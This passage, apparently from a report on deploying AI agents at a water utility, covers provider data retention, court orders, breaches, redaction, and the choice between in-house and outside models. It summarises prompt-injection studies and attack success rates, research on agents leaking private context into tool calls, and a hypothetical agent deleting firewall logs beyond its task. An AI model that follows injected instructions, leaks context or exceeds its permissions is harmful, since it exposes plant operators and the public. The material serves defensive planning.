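Terms can also change while a plant is using a model. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. Its reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Retention can also help the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without watching traffic over time.

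InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use the new model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. This data had stayed within AWS for every earlier Bedrock model. AWS has since labelled the data-sharing setting "legacy", and its current terms keep the stored text inside AWS again, so what a utility learned in June would be out of date by November.

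The current documents are not fully consistent either. Google Cloud tells customers they must share data with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The utility should ask for a written answer about the exact model and service it plans to use.

### Court orders and break-ins

A legal duty to keep records overrides a provider's normal deletion schedule. In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other news organisations wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The Decoder reported that the order applied to most kinds of ChatGPT account and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement, although these customers had no part in the dispute.

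The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep most of the logs it had already saved. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI did not have to keep older data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but it did have to continue preserving data from certain agreed accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* stated in October 2025 that the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

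If a similar order covered the waterworks' queries for four months, the provider's store would grow from 26 million tokens to about 130 million. Preserving the queries would not make them public, and a court might never look at the pump readings in them, but a thief would have more time to reach the stored copies.

A break-in at one of the provider's suppliers can also expose the provider's customers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company whose software OpenAI used on its API website. The attacker copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, among other account details. OpenAI wrote that the attacker had not entered its own systems or obtained chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details.

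According to OpenAI, the breach would have exposed the name and email address of whoever manages an affected waterworks' API account, but no plant summaries. Those details could still help someone write a convincing fake message from the provider. How the breach happened also shows that a utility that examines only its model provider will miss the other companies whose software the provider uses.

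### Tools that nobody approved

All of these terms apply to a service the utility has chosen and pays for, but an engineer stuck on a fault may paste the PLC program into whatever assistant is open in the browser. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung Electronics had banned staff from using tools such as ChatGPT after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code.

The terms for free tools can protect data much less. When someone uses the unpaid version of the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini, Google may use the text to improve its products. Human reviewers may read the text after Google disconnects it from the user's account. However, a PLC program with a utility's name in its comments would still identify the utility. Google tells users not to submit confidential information to these services. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and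 the UK, Google applies the paid version's data rules to the free services too.

Pasting a full control program into an AI tool once can do more damage than sending months of summaries. The program might come to 20,000 tokens, less than the waterworks sends its approved provider in an hour, but it contains the plant's logic, and the utility would have no record of the transfer. The employee may not have installed anything, because office software that the company has already approved may include AI features, as *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out. A ban is also hard to enforce if staff find the tools useful, though an approved assistant with known terms may reduce the temptation to use them.

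### An agent that gives its context away

An agent can also leak information through its own tools, wherever its model runs. Suppose the waterworks agent can order from a pump supplier using a form with a comments field. The agent is allowed to read the asset inventory to choose the right part. It isn't allowed to send the inventory to the supplier, but ordinary access controls cover only whether it can use the order tool, not what it writes in the comments.

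*The Claws in Plain Sight* tested this kind of leak with five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. Each had to prepare a product offer by filling in a tool call. Its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a memo that claimed the offer required these details. The researchers used six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of strictness in the privacy policy's limits on using the details. Each configuration went through all 24 combinations, for a total of 120 sessions.

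The models disclosed protected details in 60 sessions, with rates ranging from 20.8% to 75.0% across models. When a model leaked anything, it disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four details. The overall rate fell from 66.7% under the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the three Claude configurations disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions.

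The test was small, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy. The personal details are only a stand-in for plant data, and the researchers captured the tool calls on their own machine, so no information reached an outsider. Even so, the results suggest that a sentence in the agent's instructions will not reliably keep the asset inventory out of the comments field. The leak would also be easy to miss, because the order would be correct and many interfaces do not show the operator the full tool call.

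In the closest documented case outside the laboratory, Alibaba Cloud used prompts to try to get local data from visiting AI agents. No public report appears to show an industrial agent disclosing plant data in this way.

### Sending less

The utility can find out what it reveals by saving every request its connecting software sends to the model over one day, including the tool definitions. An engineer who did not build the agent can then read a sample and write down what an outsider would learn. CISA's general advice is to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by other companies, so the utility should remove anything the agent does not need. It can then change the text, send it less often or arrange for the provider to store less.

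Redaction removes or replaces identifying details before the query leaves the site. The waterworks could turn the name and model of its dosing pump into "pump A", keep the key to these codes on site and have its own software restore the names in the answer. In this example, redaction shortens the summary from 3,000 to 2,500 tokens. This small reduction matters because the description of the plant is the same in all 8,640 summaries that the provider would hold, so a thief could get it from any one of them.

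Redacting names from a query still leaves the readings and the relations between them visible. A pump that speeds up whenever a chlorine value falls is recognisable without its name, and the provider knows from the account who the customer is. Redaction can also make the advice worse, because the model cannot use information about a known fault in a particular pump if the query does not identify the pump.

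Aggregation replaces detailed readings with totals or averages. If the waterworks sends one summary of averages each hour instead of twelve detailed ones, the daily volume falls from 864,000 tokens to 72,000. An outsider could still see the town's daily pattern of water use, but no longer when each pump starts and stops. The agent loses the same detail. If the chlorine doubled for five minutes, the hourly average would rise by only about 8%, and the agent might not mention it. The PLC and the hard-wired cut-off would still respond to the real value.

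| What the waterworks sends | Tokens sent per day | Tokens held under 30-day retention | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary every five minutes | 864,000 | 25.9 million | Plant description and detailed readings |
| Redacted summary every five minutes | 720,000 | 21.6 million | Detailed readings and how they relate |
| Full summary every hour | 72,000 | 2.2 million | Plant description and the daily pattern |
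| Redacted summary every hour | 60,000 | 1.8 million | The daily pattern |
| Full summary every five minutes, zero retention | 864,000 | None in the ordinary case | Everything while the provider processes it |

Instead of calling the model on a timetable, the waterworks could also have an ordinary program compare readings with fixed limits and call the model only when a reading falls outside them. Ten calls a day would use 30,000 tokens, even with the full summary in each call.

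Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts or responses once it has answered. This removes the largest routine store of the utility's data, and it kept API customers with such agreements outside the 2025 preservation order. The provider still receives the same data. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of flagged queries. The agreement does not affect the utility's own logs or any outside tool servers.

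A developer can also accidentally use features that a zero-retention agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic lets customers with zero retention use features that store data, such as its file storage, but applies each feature's normal retention. On Bedrock, AWS warns that turning off storage in an individual request does not guarantee zero retention, because data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review. For zero retention, the customer has to set the retention mode to "none".

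OpenAI offers zero retention only to customers it approves, and it reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular models after giving notice. Anthropic normally doesn't offer it for its most capable models, but its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible customers. AWS has set that exception to end on 31 December 2026 for Bedrock customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing ways to combine monitoring with privacy. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began to introduce in autumn 2026, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send any flags to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, but a town waterworks may lack the staff to manage the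 storage and review the flags. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for finding risks across several interactions while still offering zero retention.

The waterworks could reasonably start by sending redacted hourly summaries under zero-retention terms and keeping network diagrams and PLC programs out of every query. If the agent needs those documents to do its job, the utility can run a model in-house or not use the agent for that task.

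## Choosing between an outside provider and a model run in-house

If the waterworks runs its language model in-house, its network diagrams and PLC programs never reach a model provider. Malicious instructions in a contractor's note can still reach the model, and the waterworks has to secure and maintain the model itself.

### Four ways to run the model

In the simplest arrangement, a public API, the utility sends queries to machines that serve many customers and pays for the tokens it uses. In a dedicated cloud deployment, a cloud company reserves computing capacity for the utility to run a closed or open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, so the utility can also run one on its own hardware. It can also combine a local model with an outside one and route each query according to how sensitive it is.

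A supplier that sells a finished agent has already chosen one of these arrangements, and may not say which in its brochure. CISA advises plants to ask where the model runs and whether the product can work on site, or at least without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Some OT devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection to function.

The simplest rule for routing queries between the local model and the API goes by where the text came from. Anything from the store of PLC programs goes to the local model, and the redacted hourly summary goes to the API. Ordinary software can apply that rule without interpreting the text, whereas a language model that judged each query's sensitivity could itself be manipulated by an injection. The rule has to cover the whole session, because each pass through the agent's loop sends the full context. Once the agent opens a PLC program, every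 later query in that session contains the program and must stay on site. If the local model stops working, the software should report a fault instead of sending the query to the API.

| | Public API | Dedicated cloud deployment | Open-weight model on own hardware | Mix routed by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Provider receives every query | Cloud company controls the machines; the contract sets who sees and stores queries | Queries stay on site unless a tool sends them out | Sensitive queries stay on site if the routing works |
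| Resistance to injection | Varies widely by model | Same as for that model elsewhere | Varies widely by model | An attacker can aim at the weaker model |
| Capability | Newest and strongest models | Whatever the cloud company offers or the utility loads | Some months behind the best, and further behind on small hardware | Strong for ordinary work, weaker for sensitive work |
| Updates | Provider decides when | Depends on the contract and the model | Owner decides when and does the work | Two timetables |
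| Availability | Needs the internet and the provider | Needs the internet and the cloud company | Works offline, but stops if the server fails | Each model can cover some of the other's work |
| Supply-chain risk | Provider, its subcontractors and loss of access | The same, plus the origin of any weights the utility loads | Origin of the weights and of the software that runs them | All of these |
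| Staff needs | Lowest | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Cost | Pay per use | Reserved capacity, usually paid for even when idle | Hardware first, then electricity and staff | Both kinds of bill |

A cloud company may still store queries sent to "dedicated" machines, which are reserved for one customer, so the utility needs to know the retention terms for the exact model it uses. If the utility rents machines and loads an open-weight model itself, the model's developer receives no data, but the cloud company still controls the hardware.

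### What the owner takes over

Running the model on site keeps the data from an outside provider, so no outside company stores the waterworks' summaries or can be ordered by a court to preserve them. This only prevents disclosure through model queries. The agent can still copy its context into an order form, and it can still follow instructions in a document, as the locally run model in veganmosfet's test did.

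The owner also has to patch the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. It can have security flaws like any network software, so someone at the waterworks has to watch for warnings about them, test the fixes and install them. Fixing a weakness in the model itself is harder, because the owner has to train the model further or replace it, and then test the whole agent again.

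The owner of an in-house model is also responsible for logging. If a utility keeps every query for investigations, the log will contain the same plant data that the utility did not want a provider to hold. A thief on the office network could find the log, so it needs access controls and a deletion date. No provider monitors an in-house model's traffic for signs of a stolen password.

Checking where the weights came from may be the least familiar of these jobs. Developers often publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which the utility can compare with one calculated from its own copy. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but the utility can't tell from it how the developer trained the model or whether the model behaves differently in some rare situation.

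Many downloads are also copies that third parties have modified. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on relations with China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Someone may have compressed a copy to fit smaller machines or trained it on new data, and its name may not show which model it came from. The utility should therefore download from the original developer where it can, record the exact version and keep its own copy. It should ask its suppliers to do the same. CISA recommends that plants request a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and details of the AI models in the product.

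### How closed and open-weight models resist injection

In the Purdue University test of industrial documents, three small open-weight models did far worse than the closed ones. Claude Sonnet did best of the five, but its results varied widely by type of attack. Watson and colleagues made it omit information in 5% of attempts, leak something in 2% and break the required format in 1%. They succeeded much more often at making it replace a fact. A broader test found no such gap between open and closed models.

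In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 computer tasks, such as repairing software and setting up systems. They hid hostile text in the files and program output that each agent would encounter, using 56 different attacks. The agents could run any command inside a sealed test machine, and another language model judged whether the hidden text had influenced their actions. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average. The table shows results for eight of the models.

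| Model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 29.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | Closed | 41.9% |

The seven open-weight models average 20.2%, and the closed models average 20.7%, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose low score came from a spending limit that cut its runs short. Capability did not reliably protect a model either. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so an operator would have had little reason to look further.

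A low score can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack, since Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of the tasks even without an attack. The software around the model also made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful cases in two commercial coding agents that used the same models, only 22.4% succeeded again.

The largest open-weight model in that test has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included larger models. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final answer also concealed the action. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro,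 both closed models. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 4.8%.

The researchers then ran a selection of the successful attacks against every model. These worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 53% on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in this competition, though some closed models were just as bad. Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. A contractor writing an attack into a work order would have neither advantage. But even a 0.5% success rate is a risk if someone can keep trying, since 200 attempts would produce one success on average.

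Newer open-weight models may be catching up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found the model potentially more robust against agent hijacking, its term for this kind of attack, than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That baseline was low, since NIST had reported in September 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models.

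None of these tests compares the strongest closed and open-weight models of late 2026 on plant documents. The results so far support choosing a model by its own record and testing it inside the agent the utility plans to use. For utilities in the United States, FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a government platform where energy companies can upload models, attack them and compare how easily they succumb to attacks or leak information.

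### The argument over Chinese models

Some of the strongest models a utility can download are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies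 Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The chairs found that companies adopt Chinese models because the models cost little, are easy to adapt and perform nearly as well as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

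DeepSeek's price advantage is recent. In 2025, NIST calculated that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The chairs mainly worry about a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through small American carriers despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that a model would be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the original.

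The comparison with Huawei is weaker on spying, because a file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself and the utility controls the software and tools around it. The chairs accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the model on American servers. They make a stronger point when they warn that the model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Any downloaded model has this problem, but a buyer who distrusts the developer has more reason to worry about it.

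Dependence on a model's developer is also a concern. Some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither would normally stop the utility from running a copy already on its server, but it might not get the next version. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. The utility can keep its own model quick to replace by using standard tool formats and maintaining a set of questions for testing any replacement.

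Some of the dispute has little to do with safety at a plant. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six developers of training their models on answers extracted from American models in breach of the terms of use. If the accusation is true, it may influence what Congress allows, but training a model this way does not cause it to choose a wrong setpoint. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

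For an American waterworks, the chairs' recommendations may matter most. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban is only a proposal, but it could plausibly cover chlorine dosing. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that utilities would "as always" put lower upfront costs ahead of security.

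The chairs also concede that no US developer yet matches the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. A plant may not need all three. Honeywell used Nvidia's Nemotron to sort building alarms, and the waterworks could try a similar model first. It would then need to consider a Chinese model only if the alternatives failed.

### What 288 decisions a day cost

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) provides a recent measurement that can be used to estimate the price of each of the waterworks' 288 daily decisions. In November 2026, agents running on three Claude models handled requests to let solar plants on a simulated grid export more power, and Xia recorded the API cost of each episode. An episode includes all the model's tool calls, so it is closer to a full decision than to a single query.

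| Model | Per decision | Per day | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.002 | $0.58 | $210 | $1,051 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.047 | $13.54 | $4,941 | $24,703 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.072 | $20.74 | $7,569 | $37,843 |

A chlorine decision might need more or fewer steps than a grid decision. In Xia's study, lengthening the instructions with written checking rules changed the cost only a little, raising it to $0.078 for Opus and lowering it to $0.041 for Sonnet.

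The price of suitable hardware depends mostly on the size of the model. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and one with 230 billion needs about 230 gigabytes. The small model fits on a desktop graphics card, while the large one typically needs a server with several specialised processors. Hardware prices change quickly, so a current quotation is better than a published average. The utility can calculate in advance the hardware price above which the API would be cheaper.

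If a server draws 500 watts on average and electricity is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs $657 a year to power, three times the API bill for Haiku. If the server replaced Opus for five years, the saved API fees would cover the electricity and leave $34,558 for hardware. But someone has to patch the server, check its logs and test new models. If that takes one day a month at $500 a day, staff time adds $30,000 over five years. That leaves $4,558, far less than the price of a server with several specialised processors. If the server replaced Sonnet, staff time and electricity alone would cost more than the API.

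A small model on a desktop graphics card would be much cheaper to buy, but it should then be compared with Haiku, and no card can pay for itself by replacing a bill of $210 a year. Using the API also takes some staff time, though probably less than running a model in-house. On these assumptions, the waterworks would be paying extra for an in-house model to get confidentiality or the ability to work offline.

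The result changes with volume. A company with 40 such plants would pay about $303,000 a year for Opus, and its plants would together need one decision every 7.5 seconds. To run the open-weight model, they might share a few servers and one maintenance team. But that model might make worse decisions than Opus, and one bad decision could cost more than the yearly difference in price.

### When a provider fails, changes the model or withdraws it

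An outage is the simplest way to lose access to a model. If a service is available 99.9% of the time, the agent will miss about 105 of its 105,120 decisions in a year, possibly all in a row. Even an open-weight model can become unavailable when another company hosts it. During the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, API problems temporarily interrupted attacks on SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A model on the utility's own server would keep working if the internet connection failed, but a small utility may have only one such server and, if it breaks, may wait weeks for a spare part.

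Providers also replace models. They may point a product name to a newer version without any change in the utility's software, or announce a retirement date. Nguyen and colleagues attacked Claude 3 Haiku, but the model was retired before they could measure how it performed without an attack. If a provider retired a model that a plant had approved, the plant would have to test another.

The replacement may be easier for an attacker to steer. In the same study, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 41.9% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the exact difference is uncertain because the two models were not tested on an identical set of runs. Among larger Gemini models, the newer one was more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reused successful attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A utility therefore has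 to test an update to know whether it makes attacks more or less likely to succeed. It should ask the provider for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and enough overlap to run both versions on the same questions. Its software should also record which version answered each query.

A plant can also lose access for legal or political reasons. The US government's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

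*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

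The case does not show that ordinary customers, such as a town waterworks, lost access to Claude. But if the waterworks also supplied a military base under a federal contract, its lawyers would have to work out whether the designation covered an agent that helps run the pumps, while two courts had reached different conclusions about related orders. A cautious manager might switch the agent off until they had an answer. This could happen however good the model was, and without any wrongdoing by the waterworks or the base.

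Any provider that hosts and updates a model has some ability to influence it, so the majority's reasoning could in principle apply to other companies. A downloaded model avoids that objection, but the House chairs object to downloaded Chinese models for other reasons. Buying from two American providers would help if an outage or dispute involved only one of them. The utility would have to test both models beforehand, because the second might misread a unit or follow an injected instruction that the first resists.

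### Falling back to the PLC and to manual work

A second model is useful, but the plant should also be able to run without any language model. CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance for switching back, such as a minimum standard of performance for the AI's output. Plants should add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their existing safety and incident procedures.

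The waterworks already has its first fallback. If the agent gives no answer, the PLC keeps adjusting the dosing pump to the last setpoint an operator approved, and the hard-wired device still cuts the power if chlorine rises too far. The PLC must always be able to continue without a reply from the model. The software should also discard old proposals, so that if the connection fails at noon and returns at three, the operator does not receive a setpoint based on the noon readings as current advice.

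The operators then take back the agent's work. They compare the chlorine trend with recent work orders and decide whether the setpoint still makes sense. If they no longer trust the sensor, they test water samples by hand. This is manageable while the PLC works, but it gets much harder if the same incident also disables the PLC or SCADA, because staff then have to adjust pumps and valves themselves around the clock.

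Few organisations seem ready to operate manually for long. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Respondents were estimating their ability to operate manually in general, not after losing an AI agent, and some of the other 85% may be able to keep part of a plant running. Even so, a utility that plans to revert to manual operation should check how many people it would need on the second night.

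An agent that works well can make this problem worse. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear. The waterworks could switch the agent off for one ordinary shift each month and have the operators make the chlorine decisions themselves. If they struggle even with the PLC running, the utility depends too much on the agent, whether the model runs in-house or with an outside provider.

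## Deciding what the agent may read, decide and command

Staff who can run the waterworks without the agent can be selective about what they hand over to it. The utility first decides which tasks need a language model and what data to provide for each. It then decides which commands will exist, which of them need a person's approval and which the agent can never issue. Starting with the tasks saves work, because the utility doesn't have to choose a model's data or commands for tasks that ordinary software can do.

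### Tasks that need a language model

CISA advises plants to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. At the waterworks, this rules out AI for several tasks. The PLC already holds the chlorine at its setpoint, and a simple program can compare a reading with a limit. A language model is more useful for reading free text, such as the contractor's note, or for answering questions that operators ask in their own words.

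The model may have less to do than its builders expect. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the equipment maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants. After an emergency shutdown, an engineer can spend hours tracing the control logic backwards to find which conditions could have caused it. The assistant does this tracing on a server at the site and cannot write to the control system.

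The first prototype used an image-reading model to reconstruct the logic from a 6,979-page printout. Only about half of the connections it extracted were correct, and the job took 3.1 hours on four specialised processors. The developers then asked the plant's controls engineers, who said their software could export the same logic as a table, which an ordinary program loads in under ten seconds.

The second prototype was an agent that chose its own tool calls. The developers saw that the questions it had to handle required eight operations, such as tracing a signal back to its sources, and wrote a fixed sequence of steps for each. The language model now only explains the result and, when simple rules fail, works out which operation the user wants. On 40 test questions, the fixed version scored 94% for correctness and the agent scored 85%. The median response time was 4.8 seconds for the fixed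 version and 14.2 seconds for the agent. The agent sometimes answered without looking anything up.

The test favoured the fixed version because the questions came from templates built around the eight operations and another language model graded the answers. Fu and Gabriel's rule is to "enumerate before delegating", but they still recommend an agent when nobody can list the steps in advance.

The waterworks could apply this rule when an operator asks why chlorine use has risen. Ordinary software would fetch a week of dosing readings and every work order on the dosing equipment, and the model would explain them. The contractor's note could still distort the explanation, but it could not trigger a tool call because the model would have no tools. But operators could ask only the kinds of question that somebody had planned for.

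### A permission table for the waterworks

Some tasks will still justify an agent with tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and giving each agent only the access its task requires. The guidance addresses office IT, so a plant has reason to be at least as strict.

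One of its invented examples shows why an agent's limits have to be set in its permissions. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access to every file. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The SCADA tool in veganmosfet's tests had a similar flaw, since only a written warning restrained the model. The waterworks could instead build a tool that can only propose a chlorine setpoint within a range engineers have chosen. The agent would then have no tool for carrying out an injected instruction to stop a pump.

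The agent should not decide how serious its own request is. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test in which language-model agents run a simulated reactor plant, fixed rules assign each action an authority level based on the equipment and the state of the plant. The rules block every attempt to disable a safety system, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading an agent to describe the attempt as routine.

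| What the agent might do | Rule at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Read hourly averages, alarms and work orders | Allowed, from copies outside the OT network |
| Read PLC programs, network diagrams or staff email | No access |
| Draft a work order | Allowed, but a supervisor issues it |
| Propose a chlorine setpoint within the engineers' range | Allowed, but an operator decides |
| Stop a pump, or go outside the range | No such command exists |
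| Change an alarm limit, PLC code or the hard-wired cut-off | Never, even with approval |
| Change its own permissions or delete logs | Never, even with approval |

Writing "ask first" in every row postpones each decision until the request arrives, when the person answering may be busy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. The comparison is rough because anyone who had chosen "never" for an action did not see the request.

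### Keeping the safety device out of reach

CISA and its partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because of concerns about reliability. They warn that the models may invent information and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that OT requires.

Models have improved since that guidance appeared in December 2025, and greater accuracy weakens part of the argument. But a more accurate language model still reads text that outsiders can write, and it may still answer the same question differently on two occasions. The waterworks' hard-wired device takes in one measurement and no text, and an engineer can test it by feeding in a signal above the limit.

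It is less clear which decisions count as safety decisions. The agencies may mean only the cut-off device, or they may also mean the setpoint, because wrongly dosed water can make people ill. The device in this example reacts only to too much chlorine. If the agent proposed too little and the operator agreed, the device would do nothing and microbes could survive. Engineers should therefore treat the lower end of the permitted range as a safety limit too, and program both ends into the PLC where the agent cannot change them. A utility that counts choosing the setpoint as a safety decision should delete the setpoint row from the table and let the agent only explain what happened.

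*OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents in chemical plants, distinguishes between the control system that regulates normal operation, the independent safety system and the operator's response to a fault. It notes that neither automatic system necessarily determines the best response, which leaves room for an agent to advise the operator. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) likewise keeps the agent subordinate to the safety systems and never gives the model authority to execute an action.

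The cut-off device has to be physically as well as organisationally independent of the agent. If its limit were a SCADA value that the agent's account could write, one injected instruction could raise both the setpoint and the limit. The device therefore needs its own wiring and no connection to the agent's software or accounts.

### Moving data out without opening a way in

CISA prefers that the OT side push data out to the agent. Letting the agent log in to the historian at any time is the easiest way to supply it with readings, but an intruder who took over the agent would inherit that access. Instead, the historian would send a copy of the readings every hour to a server in a buffer zone, a small network with one firewall facing OT and another facing the office. The agent would read the copy there.

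CISA also recommends one-way transfer for data that goes on to business networks. Firewall rules can enforce this, and so can a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction.

If an agent uses an engineer's account and permissions, no one can tell from the log which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends. It also recommends that software check the agent's permissions at every request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date an hour later.

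| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
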